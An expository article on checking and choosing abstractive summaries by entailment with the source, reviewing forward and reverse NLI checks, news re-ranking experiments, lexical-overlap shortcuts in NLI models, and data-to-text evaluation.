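# Selecting Among Candidate Summaries by Two-Way Entailment With the Source

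## How entailment is used to check a summary

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer program to produce a shorter version of a document. Early systems mostly copied sentences from the document. Current systems are usually abstractive, meaning that they generate new sentences, which can contain kinds of errors that copied sentences rarely do. A summary may include something the source does not support, which researchers call a hallucination, or leave out something important. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence news summaries they examined. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, still found them in about 6% of the sentences that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced. The two studies used different documents and units of measurement, so comparing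 them gives only a rough measure of progress. For omissions, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, a study of medical summaries, cite rates from 3–4% in controlled settings up to 47% in evaluations of whole patient encounters.

A summariser can easily produce many candidate summaries of one document. A second program can then choose among them if it has a workable test of a good summary. One such test comes from a neighbouring field, the study of entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

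### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

In natural language inference (NLI), a model takes one text, the premise, as true and compares another text, the hypothesis, against it. The model labels the hypothesis "entailed" if it follows from the premise, "contradicted" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected some 570,000 such pairs, enough to train neural networks. They showed workers the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" follows from this caption. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs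 may or may not be puppies and the caption mentions no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the caption, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

A model trained on pairs like these returns three probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "entailed" is the entailment score.

The workers who labelled Bowman and colleagues' data could draw on what they knew about the world, so "entailed" in this data means something closer to "any sensible reader would conclude" than to strict logical consequence. When other workers relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, they agreed least about neutral. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. The training data is therefore least clear about what counts as neutral, which a summary checker has to distinguish from entailment.

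### Why "neutral" counts as an error

In ordinary NLI, a neutral hypothesis is acceptable. The sentence about the puppies and the stick correctly answers a request for something that might be true. In a summary, a neutral sentence is misleading because readers take the summary as a report of the source, which they usually have not read. If a summary of an article about two dogs mentions a stick, they will believe the article mentioned one.

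Most checkers therefore treat neutral and contradicted claims the same way. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) labels both "not supported". Its method splits a claim into smaller ones and looks for evidence for each in the source. If any sub-claim is neutral, the whole claim is not supported. In the paper's example, a summary sentence says that charity can be wrong because the giver has the wrong intentions and because it perpetuates dependency. The source supports only one of these reasons, so the sentence fails. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies the same rule to large language models acting as judges, so a sentence that adds information absent from the source is not faithful.

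Here, a summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. A summary can be either one without the other. One that repeats a newspaper's misprint is faithful but false. Maynez and colleagues describe an article about the London mayoral contest that never mentions the year; a summary that correctly places the election in 2016 is factual but unfaithful. Human writers often add unsupported details too. In that study, 76.9% of the BBC journalists' own summaries contained at least one unsupported word, by the unanimous judgment of three annotators.

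Researchers also sort hallucinations by where the bad content comes from. An intrinsic hallucination distorts material in the source, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If a source on COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China and the summary reports that China has begun clinical trials, the hallucination is extrinsic.

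*NLI to the Rescue*, by Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya, matches these types to the NLI labels, treating contradicted text as intrinsic hallucination, neutral text as extrinsic hallucination, and entailed text as free of hallucination. The match is good but not exact. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". They class this as intrinsic because it scrambles names and offices that appear in the article, but their stated objection is only that the article does not confirm it, which is closer to neutral than to contradicted. The difference hardly matters for choosing a summary, because both labels count against it.

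How much outside knowledge to allow does matter. Maynez and colleagues would accept a hallucination that is true and improves the summary, but they also found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, so a strict rule seems a sensible default. Ding and colleagues keep a separate class for sentences that follow from the source only with the help of outside knowledge. About 9% of the sentences in their data fell into this class. In their example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A reader who doesn't know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would think the summary had made this up. An NLI model may classify such a sentence as entailed or not, depending on what its training data contained about the subject.

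### The forward and reverse checks

Entailment has a direction. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal", but not the reverse. A summary can therefore be tested in two ways, by checking whether the source entails the summary and whether the summary entails the source.

The forward check takes the source as premise:

**forward score = P(entailed | premise = source, hypothesis = summary)**

The reverse check swaps the roles:

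**reverse score = P(entailed | premise = summary, hypothesis = source)**

The reverse check usually breaks the source into separate facts and tests whether each one follows from the summary. Using both checks together is called two-way, or bidirectional, entailment. It does not require a special model. *RAmBLA* (2024), a framework for testing language models on biomedical tasks, runs an ordinary one-way NLI model once in each direction. There are several rules for combining the results.

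This example uses an invented source of three sentences: "The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday. Inspectors had found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will take six weeks." An ideal NLI model would treat four candidate summaries as follows.

| Candidate summary | Forward check | Reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two supports. Repairs will take six weeks. | Passes | Passes |
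| The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two supports. Repairs will take six weeks and cost £2 million. | Fails: the source gives no cost | Passes |
| The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday. Repairs will take six weeks. | Passes | Fails: the cracks are missing |
| The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two supports. Repairs will take eight weeks. | Fails: the source contradicts "eight" | Fails: "six weeks" no longer follows |

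The invented cost shows up only in the forward direction, and the dropped cracks only in the reverse. A distorted fact shows up in both, because the summary states something wrong and omits the correct version. The two directions resemble precision and recall in information retrieval, and *OpeNLGauge* (2025) makes the comparison explicitly: faithfulness corresponds to precision, and coverage of the source to recall.

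The forward check is easy to pass without the reverse check. Maynez and colleagues point out that the source always entails its own first sentence. A summary that only repeated the opening sentence "The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday" would get a near-perfect forward score, but readers wouldn't learn why the bridge closed or for how long.

However, the two directions should not be checked equally strictly. Chen and Eger (2022) observe in *MENLI* that a source should entail its summary, but the two are not equivalent. A summary leaves things out on purpose, so a good one fails a reverse check that requires every fact in the source. Bedi and colleagues account for this by counting a source sentence as an omission only if it is important and the summary does not cover it. A person or model has to judge importance separately, because entailment does not measure it.

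Real NLI models also fall short of the ideal one in the table. Badathala and colleagues reviewed their model's mistakes and found that it tended to pass a bad summary when most of its content overlapped with the document. One summary named two competitors correctly and a third wrongly, and the model missed the error.

### One idea under several names

Writers sometimes use "hallucination-entailment score" or a similar phrase for the forward score when they treat a low value as a sign of hallucination. There is no single standard metric by that name, and published versions differ in ways that change the numbers. Maynez and colleagues give the entailment model the whole document and the whole summary. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a language model to split the text into claims and pairs each claim with the most relevant passage of the source. It then averages the entailment probabilities and subtracts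 the average from one, so a high "hallucination score" is bad. *Faithful by Design* (2026), on summaries of clinical trials, reports an "entailment_mean", where high is good.

A summary's score also depends on how the entailment probabilities of its claims are combined, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the method. Suppose a summary makes three claims with entailment probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10. The average is about 0.68, which looks tolerable, and the HalluScan formula gives a hallucination score of about 0.32. The same summary fails under the rule of Eliav and colleagues because one claim has no support.

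### Re-ranking and filtering

Candidate summaries come from three main sources. Beam search builds a text word by word while keeping several of the most probable partial versions. The finished versions can all serve as candidates, but they are often near-duplicates. Random sampling draws each next word according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs usually give more varied texts. Several systems can also each summarise the document, as in the study by Maynez and colleagues, who chose among the outputs of four.

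A system can use the candidates' scores to re-rank or filter them. Re-ranking keeps the candidate with the highest score, even when every candidate is bad. Filtering rejects every candidate whose score falls below a threshold, so it may return nothing.

A re-ranker only needs scores that put the candidates for one source in the right order, while a filter applies one threshold to every source and so needs scores that are comparable across sources. Suppose the faithful summary scores 0.6 and the unfaithful one 0.5 for one article, and 0.9 and 0.8 for another. A re-ranker picks correctly both times, but no single threshold works for both articles, because any cut-off low enough to keep the faithful summary at 0.6 also lets through the unfaithful one at 0.8.

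Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, tested metrics on two tasks: ordering a pair of summaries of the same article, and separating faithful from unfaithful summaries across articles. They had people edit summaries of news articles to introduce a single error, which gave 889 pairs of unedited and edited summaries. On the 693 pairs where the editors worked from a fixed list of error types, BARTScore, which rates a summary by the probability a language model assigns it given the article, ranked the unedited version first 91.9% of the time. Across all the articles, its ROC AUC was only 60.1%. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn faithful summary outscores a randomly drawn unfaithful one, so guessing gives 50%. SummaC, which uses entailment, ordered 68.4% of the pairs correctly and had a ROC AUC of 55.9%. The best of the twelve metrics at separating summaries across articles, a question-answering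 method with a ROC AUC of 71.5%, came only fourth at ordering pairs, so the choice of metric should depend on the task.

The best threshold also varies between collections of text. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine sets of human judgements on summaries from two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and the BBC-based XSum. For every metric they examined, the best threshold was on average higher on CNN/DailyMail. XSum summaries differ more from the wording of their articles, so even faithful ones score low, and a threshold tuned on one collection is likely to work poorly on the other. Bedi and colleagues address this by setting a new threshold for each setting, using a sample of local documents with known errors.

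### Two statistics

Balanced accuracy is the average of a filter's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 50%. This average is useful when one kind of summary is much more common than the other. About three quarters of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated contained a hallucination, so a filter that rejected everything would have an ordinary accuracy of about 75% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. On the same summaries, Badathala and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 77% with an NLI model that had no training on hallucinations.

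Spearman correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from -1 for opposite orders through 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. It suits testing whether a score rises and falls with the grades human judges give to summaries. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.431 between entailment scores and human judgements of faithfulness, but only 0.264 with judgements of factuality. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since the score compares the summary with its source and doesn't check it against outside facts.

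## Choosing news summaries by entailment: two early experiments

Entailment scores can agree with human judgements overall and still be of little use for choosing a summary. The candidates for one article may be too alike for the scores to separate them, or they may all be bad. Two groups of researchers therefore tested how well entailment scores choose between summaries of news articles. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, re-ranked candidates from one summariser and concluded that NLI models were not yet good enough for this task. A year later, Maynez and colleagues chose among the outputs of four summarisers and got more faithful summaries. Developers still use the human labels from both studies. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large language models, takes 400 test items from the 2019 study and 1,250 from the 2020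 one.

### Re-ranking the candidates of one summariser

Falke and colleagues began by counting errors in the summaries that three neural systems had written for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The system that stayed closest to the article's wording made errors in 8% of its summaries, compared with 25% and 26% for the two that reworded more freely. Those two systems still scored higher on ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Many of the errors came from joining the subject of one clause to the verb of another. For example, from an article about a pregnant duchess and her son, one system produced "prince george is due to give birth to her second child".

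The error counts came from crowdsourcing workers, who saw each summary sentence by sentence beside the full article and marked every sentence correct, incorrect or unclear. Few of them would have known the word "entailment", so the researchers asked whether each sentence was "correct given the information in the article". Added information counted as incorrect, so "correct" here means faithful. The researchers merged the workers' labels using a statistical model that gives reliable workers more weight, then compared the result with their own careful labels for 50 summaries. Agreement levelled off at nine workers, with a kappa of 0.74. A summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect.

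To score a candidate S with sentences s₁ to sₙ, they compared each of its sentences with every sentence d of the article:

**score(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ max over d of P(entailed | premise = d, hypothesis = sⱼ)**

The score takes the maximum over article sentences because one supporting sentence is enough. It then takes the mean over summary sentences because all of them need support.

Both steps can go wrong. Taking the maximum penalises a summary sentence for combining facts from different article sentences, and taking the mean lets a well-supported sentence make up for an invented one. In the Mill Lane bridge example, one faithful summary reads "The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two supports. Repairs will take six weeks." Its first sentence combines two sentences of the article, and neither entails it alone. Suppose its best match gives 0.30 and the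 second sentence gets 0.98, for a mean of 0.64. An unfaithful summary with an invented cost, "The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday. Repairs will take six weeks and cost £2 million", could get 0.98 and 0.30, which gives the same mean. SummaC later refined this sentence-by-sentence comparison.

For the main experiment, the researchers chose the summariser with the 26% error rate because its version of beam search gives more varied candidates. They sampled five candidates for each of 200 articles. For 107 articles, the five included both a correct and an incorrect summary, so the choice mattered. They tried five NLI models. Decomposable attention (DA) matches words without regard to their order. ESIM, InferSent and SSE are recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. BERT is a larger network that learns from a lot of ordinary text before it learns NLI. Two of the models had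 learned NLI from Bowman and colleagues' photograph captions (SNLI), and three from MultiNLI, a later collection covering several genres.

A second test avoided some of the complications of whole summaries. The models had to rank the two sentences in each of 373 pairs. Both sentences in a pair covered the same content from one article sentence, but only one was correct.

| Method of choosing | NLI training data | Incorrect summary ranked first (107 articles) | Incorrect sentence ranked first (373 pairs) |
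|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser's own order | none | 42.1% | not tested |
| Random | none | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| DA | SNLI | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| SSE | MultiNLI | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | none | not tested | 16.1% |

When choosing among whole summaries, BERT replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 25 articles and did the reverse for 10, which reduced the errors from 45 to 30. If its changes had been as likely to hurt as to help, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the gain is probably real. ESIM fixed the summary for 23 articles and made it incorrect for 20, so it barely improved on the summariser's own order. DA and SSE did worse than that order. Accuracy on ordinary NLI was a poor guide to how well a model ranked summaries. DA had 86.4% accuracy on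 SNLI but ranked summaries no better than chance.

The final test used the 100 articles from the error count. The researchers did not have the fine-tuned BERT model at the time, so they used ESIM to re-rank all 100 candidates for each article. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, with 11 articles improved and 14 made worse. A difference of three articles is too small to prove that ESIM did harm, but it clearly didn't help. The larger pool may have contributed, since 100 candidates offer more chances than five for an incorrect summary to get an undeservedly high score, but this is a guess because nobody repeated the test with fewer candidates. Because the test used ESIM, the study's best-known result, that re-ranking made things worse, is little evidence of how BERT would perform.

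### The lexical-overlap shortcut

One pair of sentences from the study makes the trouble easy to see. An article reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection the day after his death. The correct candidate reads "the home was built for former prime minister malcolm fraser and his wife tamie". The incorrect one reads "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". The models gave them these entailment scores:

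| | InferSent | DA | SSE | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence | 34% | 86% | 54% | 94% | 99% |
| Incorrect sentence | 99% | 96% | 99% | 96% | 96% |

The incorrect sentence joins "built for", from the statement about the Frasers, to "inspection", from the statement about the opening. It uses only words from the article's sentence, in their original order. Of the five models, only BERT scored the correct sentence higher, by three points. A threshold of 95% would have kept the incorrect sentence with all five models and rejected the correct one with four.

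*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes a shortcut that could produce such scores. An NLI model may learn to label a hypothesis "entailed" whenever all its words appear in the premise. The model would then correctly label "The actor paid the judge" as entailed by "The judge was paid by the actor", but it would wrongly give the same label when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words but reverses who paid whom.

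The usual training data rarely contradicts the shortcut. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about the word "not" and keep the shortcut. To test whether models had learned the shortcut, the researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, half of which the shortcut gets wrong. DA, ESIM, BERT and a fourth model were almost always right where the shortcut works, but where it fails they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. After training on 30,000 more examples of the same kinds, all the models did very well on the test except DA, which has no access to word order. This suggests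 that the problem was more in the data than in the networks.

The shortcut is especially damaging for checking summaries, because summarisers often make mistakes by rearranging the article's words. A model that relies on shared words may catch a name that isn't in the article, but it can't detect when the article's own words are combined incorrectly. It would accept the claim about Prince George's pregnancy for the same reason as the one about the home built for inspection.

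Overlap can't be the whole explanation. The correct sentence about the Frasers also consists entirely of the article's words in their original order, and InferSent gave it only 34%. Falke and colleagues suggest another cause, the shift from NLI training data to news. Photograph captions are short and describe a visible scene, whereas a news sentence may contain several names, a quotation and two subordinate clauses. This is plausible, but their results don't isolate the effect of the shift. ESIM was trained only on captions, which are surely less like news than MultiNLI is, and it still ordered more pairs correctly than any other model.

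Later work on the same 373 pairs suggests that the quality of the network also matters. The original BERT ordered 64.1% of them correctly. Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, got 71.3% from a BERT model trained on the same MultiNLI data and could not say why theirs did better. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 78.6%, and 82.6% when they added training examples that people had written to fool NLI models. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) reports 82.0% for another successor, ELECTRA, trained on MultiNLI alone. People ordered 83.9% of the pairs correctly, so most of the gap between the original BERT and people closed without any NLI data made from news.

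The same paper introduces a check on individual grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject. For the Fraser sentence, it tests whether the article supports a link between "built" and "inspection", and the other shared words don't help. The check ordered 83.6% of the pairs correctly, about as many as people did. Even a crude rule that counts how many of the summary's links also occur in the article got 74.8%, more than BERT. All these percentages need some caution. ELECTRA's accuracy on the pairs fluctuated during training while its accuracy on ordinary NLI rose steadily, so a single reported figure may partly reflect when training stopped.

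The remaining errors can be serious. One article quotes a man called Saleh, who identifies a masked militant seen in several beheading videos. Barrantes and Herudek's best model strongly favoured a summary in which Saleh himself appears in the videos. Much larger models may have the same problem. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that shared wording still influences these models' internal representations of text, from the early layers to the late ones, and that this affects their use in summarisation.

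### Choosing among the outputs of four summarisers

Maynez and colleagues used 500 BBC articles from XSum, where each summary is a single sentence. Each article had four system-written summaries and the journalist's own, for a total of 2,500. They trained their annotators in two pilot rounds instead of using crowdworkers. Three annotators read each summary and marked the words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one word in common. This rule is lenient because it ignores a word that only two annotators marked.

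Their NLI model was a large version of BERT trained on MultiNLI. Its scores correlated at 0.431 with the faithfulness judgements, compared with at most 0.197 for ROUGE, and with 0.044 for a method that generates questions from the summary and answers them from the article. For factuality, the correlation was 0.264 for entailment and at most 0.125 for ROUGE.

They then used the entailment score to choose one of the four systems' summaries for each article. The chosen summaries were faithful 31.5% of the time, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S, the best single system. That is a gain of 4.6 percentage points, or about 23 articles in 500. A random pick among the four would have been faithful about 23% of the time, but always using BertS2S is the fairer comparison. If hallucinated summaries that happen to be true also count as good, the share rose from 34.7% with BertS2S to 38.6%. More than two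 thirds of the chosen summaries still contained a hallucination.

Choosing by entailment also lowered ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, from 38.42 to 35.93. Some drop was likely, because the other three systems each scored at least six points below BertS2S. The drop may not entirely reflect worse summaries. ROUGE compares a summary with the journalist's sentence, which usually contains details missing from the article, so a summary that leaves those details out scores lower. The researchers also trained the NLI model further on their own annotations, labelling faithful summaries "entailment" and the rest "neutral". On articles held out from this training, the share of faithful summaries barely changed, at 31.7%, but ROUGE-1 recovered to 37.31.

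Maynez and colleagues describe the entailment test inconsistently. In one place they write that a summary should ideally entail the document, which is the reverse check, and their table of results reports how often it does. But when they describe choosing among systems, they use the probability that the document entails the summary, which is the forward check. The results fit the forward check much better, because the model labelled between 30% and 42% of the systems' summaries "entailed", and a single sentence can hardly ever entail a whole news article. The direction matters because they treat "neutral" as acceptable, which is right for the reverse check but not for the forward one.

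If the test was indeed the forward one, the same table indicates how well the model would work as a filter. The model labelled 41.8% of BertS2S's summaries "entailed", but the annotators found only 26.9% faithful. Even if every faithful summary passed, more than a third of those that passed were hallucinated.

### Why one experiment helped more than the other

The results of the two experiments differ less than their conclusions suggest. *AgreeSum* (2021), a study of summarising several articles at once, calls the 2020 experiment's improvements small. BERT also helped in both experiments. Falke and colleagues reported failure on their test articles, where they used ESIM, but BERT had removed a third of the errors on the 107 earlier articles. Replacing ESIM with BERT, with the candidates and the scoring rule unchanged, lowered the error rate from 39.3% to 28.0%. This is the best evidence that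 the choice of NLI model explains much of the difference between the two results.

The experiments also used different kinds of candidates. A beam from one summariser contains many versions of the same sentence, and a misreading of the article is likely to appear in most of them. For 93 of the 200 articles in the 2019 study, the five candidates were all correct or all incorrect, so no re-ranker could have changed the result. Four systems built in different ways are less likely to share a mistake, and their summaries differ more in wording. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, used candidates that differed only in a name or a number. They found that models trained on MultiNLI could not choose among these satisfactorily, so they trained a separate model on correct summaries and copies with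 a wrong name or number.

The two experiments also differed in how many summaries were wrong to begin with. In the 2019 test, 26 of the 100 original summaries were incorrect. ESIM fixed 11 of them (42%) but spoiled 14 of the 74 correct ones (19%). The overall result was worse only because there were so many more correct summaries than incorrect ones. At the same rates, a re-ranker applied to BertS2S's summaries, 73% of which were hallucinated, would have improved about 31 in every hundred and made 5 worse. The rates would not carry over exactly, since a faithful replacement is harder to find when most candidates are bad. But a re-ranker of a given quality can help a poor summariser more than a good one, and summarisers have improved a great deal since 2020.

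The scoring also differed, though the effect of this is harder to judge. XSum summaries have one sentence, so Maynez and colleagues did not need to average scores across sentences. They gave their model whole articles, which avoids penalising a sentence for combining facts. But the model had been trained on pairs of single sentences, and they acknowledge it was not ideal for article-length premises.

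### True statements that the source does not support

A perfect forward filter would have rejected 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries in the 2020 study, a higher share than for BertS2S. This is partly because XSum uses the sentence that introduces each article on the BBC's site as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. A full name or date from the introduction often does not appear again. Chen and colleagues checked the same 500 summaries and found unsupported names in 35.9% and unsupported numbers in 18.2%.

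Whether a filter should reject such additions depends first on how often they are true. Of BertS2S's summaries, 73.1% contained a hallucination, and only 7.8% were hallucinated but true. By these figures, a strict filter would reject few true summaries. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a very different result for BART, a stronger summariser. They labelled 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 of BART's XSum summaries. The source articles did not support about 30% of these, but roughly half of the unsupported ones were true. In one summary, BART had changed the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps the reader.

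Part of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary false, whereas Cao and colleagues judged each name or number separately. But some of it probably comes from a better model. Even in the 2020 study, BertS2S, which was pretrained on a large body of text, had three times as many hallucinated-but-true summaries as the system that copied most. As summarisers learn more facts, a strict filter discards more true statements.

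Some kinds of summary are expected to add information that is not in the source. In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) studied 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by the reviews' own authors. Annotators classed 44% of the sentences as explanations, such as definitions or background, and could not match two thirds of these, or about 29% of all sentences, to anything in the scientific abstract. The summaries have about 14 sentences each, so a filter that required support for every sentence would probably reject nearly all of the summaries.

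An NLI model given only the source can't solve this, because it labels both Juncker's real first name and an invented one neutral. A filter needs information from outside the source, which Cao and colleagues took from language models. They computed the probability of a name at its position in the summary, with and without the article, expecting the article to make a correct name more likely and have little effect on a wrong one. A classifier that used these two probabilities, together with whether the name occurs in the article, correctly judged the truth of 91% of the names and numbers, compared with 81% for a check on word overlap alone. You and Guo added medical textbooks and a clinical reference work to the source, and checked summaries by generating questions and comparing answers. For summaries made up only of explanations, this raised the ROC AUC from 72.7% to 81.0%.

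People also disagree about which additions are welcome. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) let annotators label unsupported content "benign" if it was true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept. The summaries came from ten language models and covered 66 passages, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them. Annotators agreed noticeably less when the borderline labels were included. Counting borderline cases also changed how the models ranked. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fourth of the ten when only clearly unwanted hallucinations counted, and joint seventh when benign and questionable ones did too.

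However, a true summary can still be unfaithful if it contradicts its source. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but misreports the passage. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines language models that make such corrections when they summarise documents containing false claims. Under its annotation instructions, a summary is faithful only if it repeats the claim at full strength, without correcting it. Someone who asks for a summary of a misleading article may need to know exactly what it claims, and a silent correction hides that. A filter therefore has good reason to treat the contradiction and neutral labels differently after all. It should reject a contradiction even if the summary is true, but it can let a neutral addition through if the reader would welcome background and a second source confirms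 it.

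## Checking both directions: text generated from structured data

The news experiments chose summaries by the forward check, which cannot detect omissions. The reverse check is easier to test in data-to-text generation, where a program turns database records into sentences. For example, it might describe a restaurant from its name, location and price range. The record lists every fact the text should contain, so nobody has to decide which omissions matter. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, ran an ordinary NLI model in both directions to find facts that a generated text had left out or invented. Developers had mostly looked for these errors with search patterns handwritten for each dataset, which take a lot of work and don't work for a new subject.

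### From data to a verdict

The data comes in triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. The paper's example has two: (Blue Spice, eat type, pub) and (Blue Spice, area, riverside). From these a system has written "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The text leaves out the pub and invents the part about children. The method has five steps:

1. A template turns each triple into a sentence. The template for "eat type" gives "Blue Spice is a pub." If a predicate has no template of its own, a universal one gives a clumsier sentence, "The eat type of Blue Spice is pub."
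2. The reverse check takes the generated text as premise and tests each fact separately. A fact passes if "entailed" is the most probable of the three labels. Any failure counts as an omission.
3. The forward check joins all the facts into one premise and tests the whole text against it. A failure counts as a hallucination.
4. The text gets one of four labels: OK, omission, hallucination, or omission and hallucination.
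5. The lowest entailment probability from any of the checks becomes the confidence score, meaning confidence that the text is correct.

For Blue Spice, the model gave these probabilities:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradicted | Neutral | Entailed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passes |
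| Both facts | Generated text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Hallucination |

The text is therefore labelled "omission and hallucination", with a confidence of 0.04. The model wrongly predicted a contradiction in both failed checks. A pub may well admit children, so the right label was "neutral", but this does not affect the verdict.

Testing the facts one at a time shows which is missing. The forward check has to use all the facts together, since one sentence may draw on several. The confidence score is stricter than the average that Falke and colleagues used for news summaries. For re-ranking or filtering, Dušek and Kasner suggest merging the three error labels into "not OK" and penalising or rejecting any text with that label. They left testing this inside a generator for future work.

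### Results in 2020

The NLI model was RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, with no further training on either dataset. The first dataset, E2E, consists of restaurant descriptions. Dušek and Kasner used the model to check 13,230 of them, written by 21 systems, and compared its verdicts with those of a handwritten script. The two agreed on 91.1% of the texts across all four labels, and on 93.3% when the labels were reduced to OK or not OK.

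The second dataset, WebNLG, is harder because it covers many subjects, including people, places and books. Crowdworkers had rated the accuracy of 2,230 texts from ten systems on a three-point scale. If an average rating of 2.5 or more counts as correct, the method agreed with the workers on just over 75% of the texts. The Spearman correlation between its confidence scores and the ratings was about 0.63. Two standard measures of word overlap, BLEU and METEOR, reached 0.59 and 0.73 on this data, but unlike the entailment check, both need a human-written text for comparison.

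The script and the crowdworkers were sometimes wrong, so Dušek and Kasner inspected 100 disagreements with their metric from each dataset. On WebNLG they sided with the metric in 42 cases and with the workers in 51. On the restaurant data they sided with the metric in 45 and with the script in 34. In the remaining cases, the right answer was unclear or both verdicts were wrong. If the restaurant sample is representative, the metric's accuracy on four labels was closer to 95% than 91.1%. That estimate assumes that the metric and the script were both right whenever they agreed, which nobody checked, and it relies on Dušek and Kasner's judgement of their own metric.

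Two smaller sets of restaurant texts had labels from experts. One contained 400 outputs of a single generator, and the other 200 descriptions written by people. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

| | 400 system outputs | 200 human-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with an error | 38 | 80 |
| Errors the metric caught | 36 | 50 |
| Correct texts it flagged | 7 | 30 |
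| Accuracy, two labels | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy, four labels | 97.8% | 60.0% |

On system outputs, the metric came close to the handwritten script's 99.5% accuracy. The metric did much worse on human-written texts, where the script reached 88.5% and calling every text correct would have given 60% on two labels. This was partly because the value "restaurant" for the type of establishment is noisy in this data. With that value excluded, the metric's accuracy rose to 76.5% and it caught 97.6% of the errors.

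The results probably fell so far because people vary their wording more than the generators of 2020 did. Current language models also vary their wording a lot, so the figures for human-written texts may be the better guide to how this NLI model would do on those models' output.

### Errors from templates and wording

Poor templates contributed to 22 of the 100 WebNLG disagreements. Dušek and Kasner had extracted the WebNLG templates automatically from the training texts. The template for nationality works for "French" but also produces "René Goscinny was French people." Another template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language" for a novel called *Aenir*. When the generated text correctly stated that *Aenir* is written in English, the model found no support for this and the metric reported a hallucination.

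Good templates help a great deal. Dušek and Kasner wrote eight by hand for the restaurant data. When they replaced these with the universal template, agreement with the script on two labels fell from 93.3% to 87.4%, and the metric flagged 66 correct texts among the 400 expert-labelled outputs, up from 7. On WebNLG the universal template did almost as well as the extracted ones, which suggests that the extracted ones were not very good.

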